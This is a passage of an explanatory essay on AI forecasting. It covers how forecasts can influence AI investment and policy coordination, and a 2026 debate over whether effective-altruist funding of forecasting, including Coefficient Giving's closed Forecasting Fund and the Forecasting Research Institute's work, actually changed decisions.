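Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. They compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a target that companies used to coordinate their plans. A shared forecast might help safety researchers and regulators coordinate in the same way. But a government that publishes a plan for a fast takeoff might persuade its rivals to race, so the probabilities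 in the funder's calculation would depend partly on the funder's choice.

People can also support the same policy for incompatible reasons. The essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs, but says that their policy conclusions may still be correct. It opposes slowing down defensive capabilities because it considers AI abnormal, and argues that the United States and its allies should keep control of the technology's direction. Such a coalition can last while its members want the same thing. In the invented example, both groups might agree to fund monitoring, but after an alarming result the first would want to use emergency controls and the second to strengthen society's defences. Before they start, they should write down what each would do after such a result.

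### Has forecasting changed funding decisions?

In 2026, a public dispute arose over whether the forecasts behind these choices are worth their cost. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* criticised spending on forecasting by effective altruists, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, and put the total at nearly $100 million. The post was written by a forecaster who had been ranked first on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year. The forecaster argued that this much money should have produced clear examples of better decisions, as donations to malaria charities have produced clear examples of lives saved. Instead, the forecaster wrote, forecasting had become part of the movement's culture, an enjoyable game that felt productive.

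The total is uncertain. A representative of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, denied that it had received millions in grants and said that most of its income came from clients. The forecaster had taken the figures from the funder's spreadsheets and promised a correction. The representative agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it misdirected to platforms and research instead of work with decision-makers.

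By then the largest funder in the dispute had changed course. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had supported forecasting since 2015 and made it a separate cause area in 2024, partly to ensure that decision-makers took forecasts into account. In February 2026 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which a commenter said had granted $15.9 million in 2025. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI, so the closure isn't good evidence that forecasting is useless. Forecasting projects may now have to compete directly with other work on AI, which seems a fairer test of their value.

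Josh Rosenberg, head of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* that the institute had influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but could not share most of the details. In his clearest public example, forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and the results showed that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain disagreements about AI's impact. Rosenberg said the institute was told that this had helped prompt Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better benchmarks, which cites the tournament.

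This is some evidence that joint forecasting can redirect money. The useful finding was that a popular kind of evidence would not settle the dispute, rather than an averaged probability. However, the example comes from an interested party and doesn't show how different the call for proposals would have been without the tournament, or whether the resulting benchmarks were worth the money.

Rosenberg also conceded that the institute had not yet identified which forecasters to trust on AI and had struggled to fit conditional forecasts to officials' needs. He said it had also recruited too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, which made it harder to compare the rival views fairly. He thought the institute's work should be judged against other research whose benefits are widespread and hard to measure, such as that of think tanks.

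Critics were not satisfied. One commenter pointed out that influence can be harmful, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened companies' safety policies. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists largely agree. That reduces the worry, but the work is confidential, so outsiders can't check it. The original critic wanted the institute to estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much its research had raised the chance of that change.

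A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, took a middle position in the discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated*. The commenter knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65 per cent forecast than on a 63 per cent one, so further gains in precision were probably not worth paying for. But people interviewed about a grant to a security think tank had valued the process of forecasting more than the numbers, because it made them ask useful questions, identify their disagreements and break their reasoning into parts. On this view, a shared model could help a funder even if its final probability were inaccurate.

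An organiser of an annual AI forecasting survey wrote on LessWrong that it was meant to show whether AI was advancing faster than people expected and whose forecasts were most accurate. The organiser said the survey's predictions were never meant to be directly useful for important decisions. The organiser was also unsure how much the survey had achieved and called the decision to run it again borderline.

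Almost all the evidence on both sides is anecdotal. One economist who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists knew of no randomised trials of how forecasts affect decisions, but was working on one. Funders could run a simpler test by recording which grants they intend to make, reading the forecasts, and then recording what they change. That would show whether forecasts affect their decisions, though they would have to follow the grants for years to learn whether the changes were improvements.
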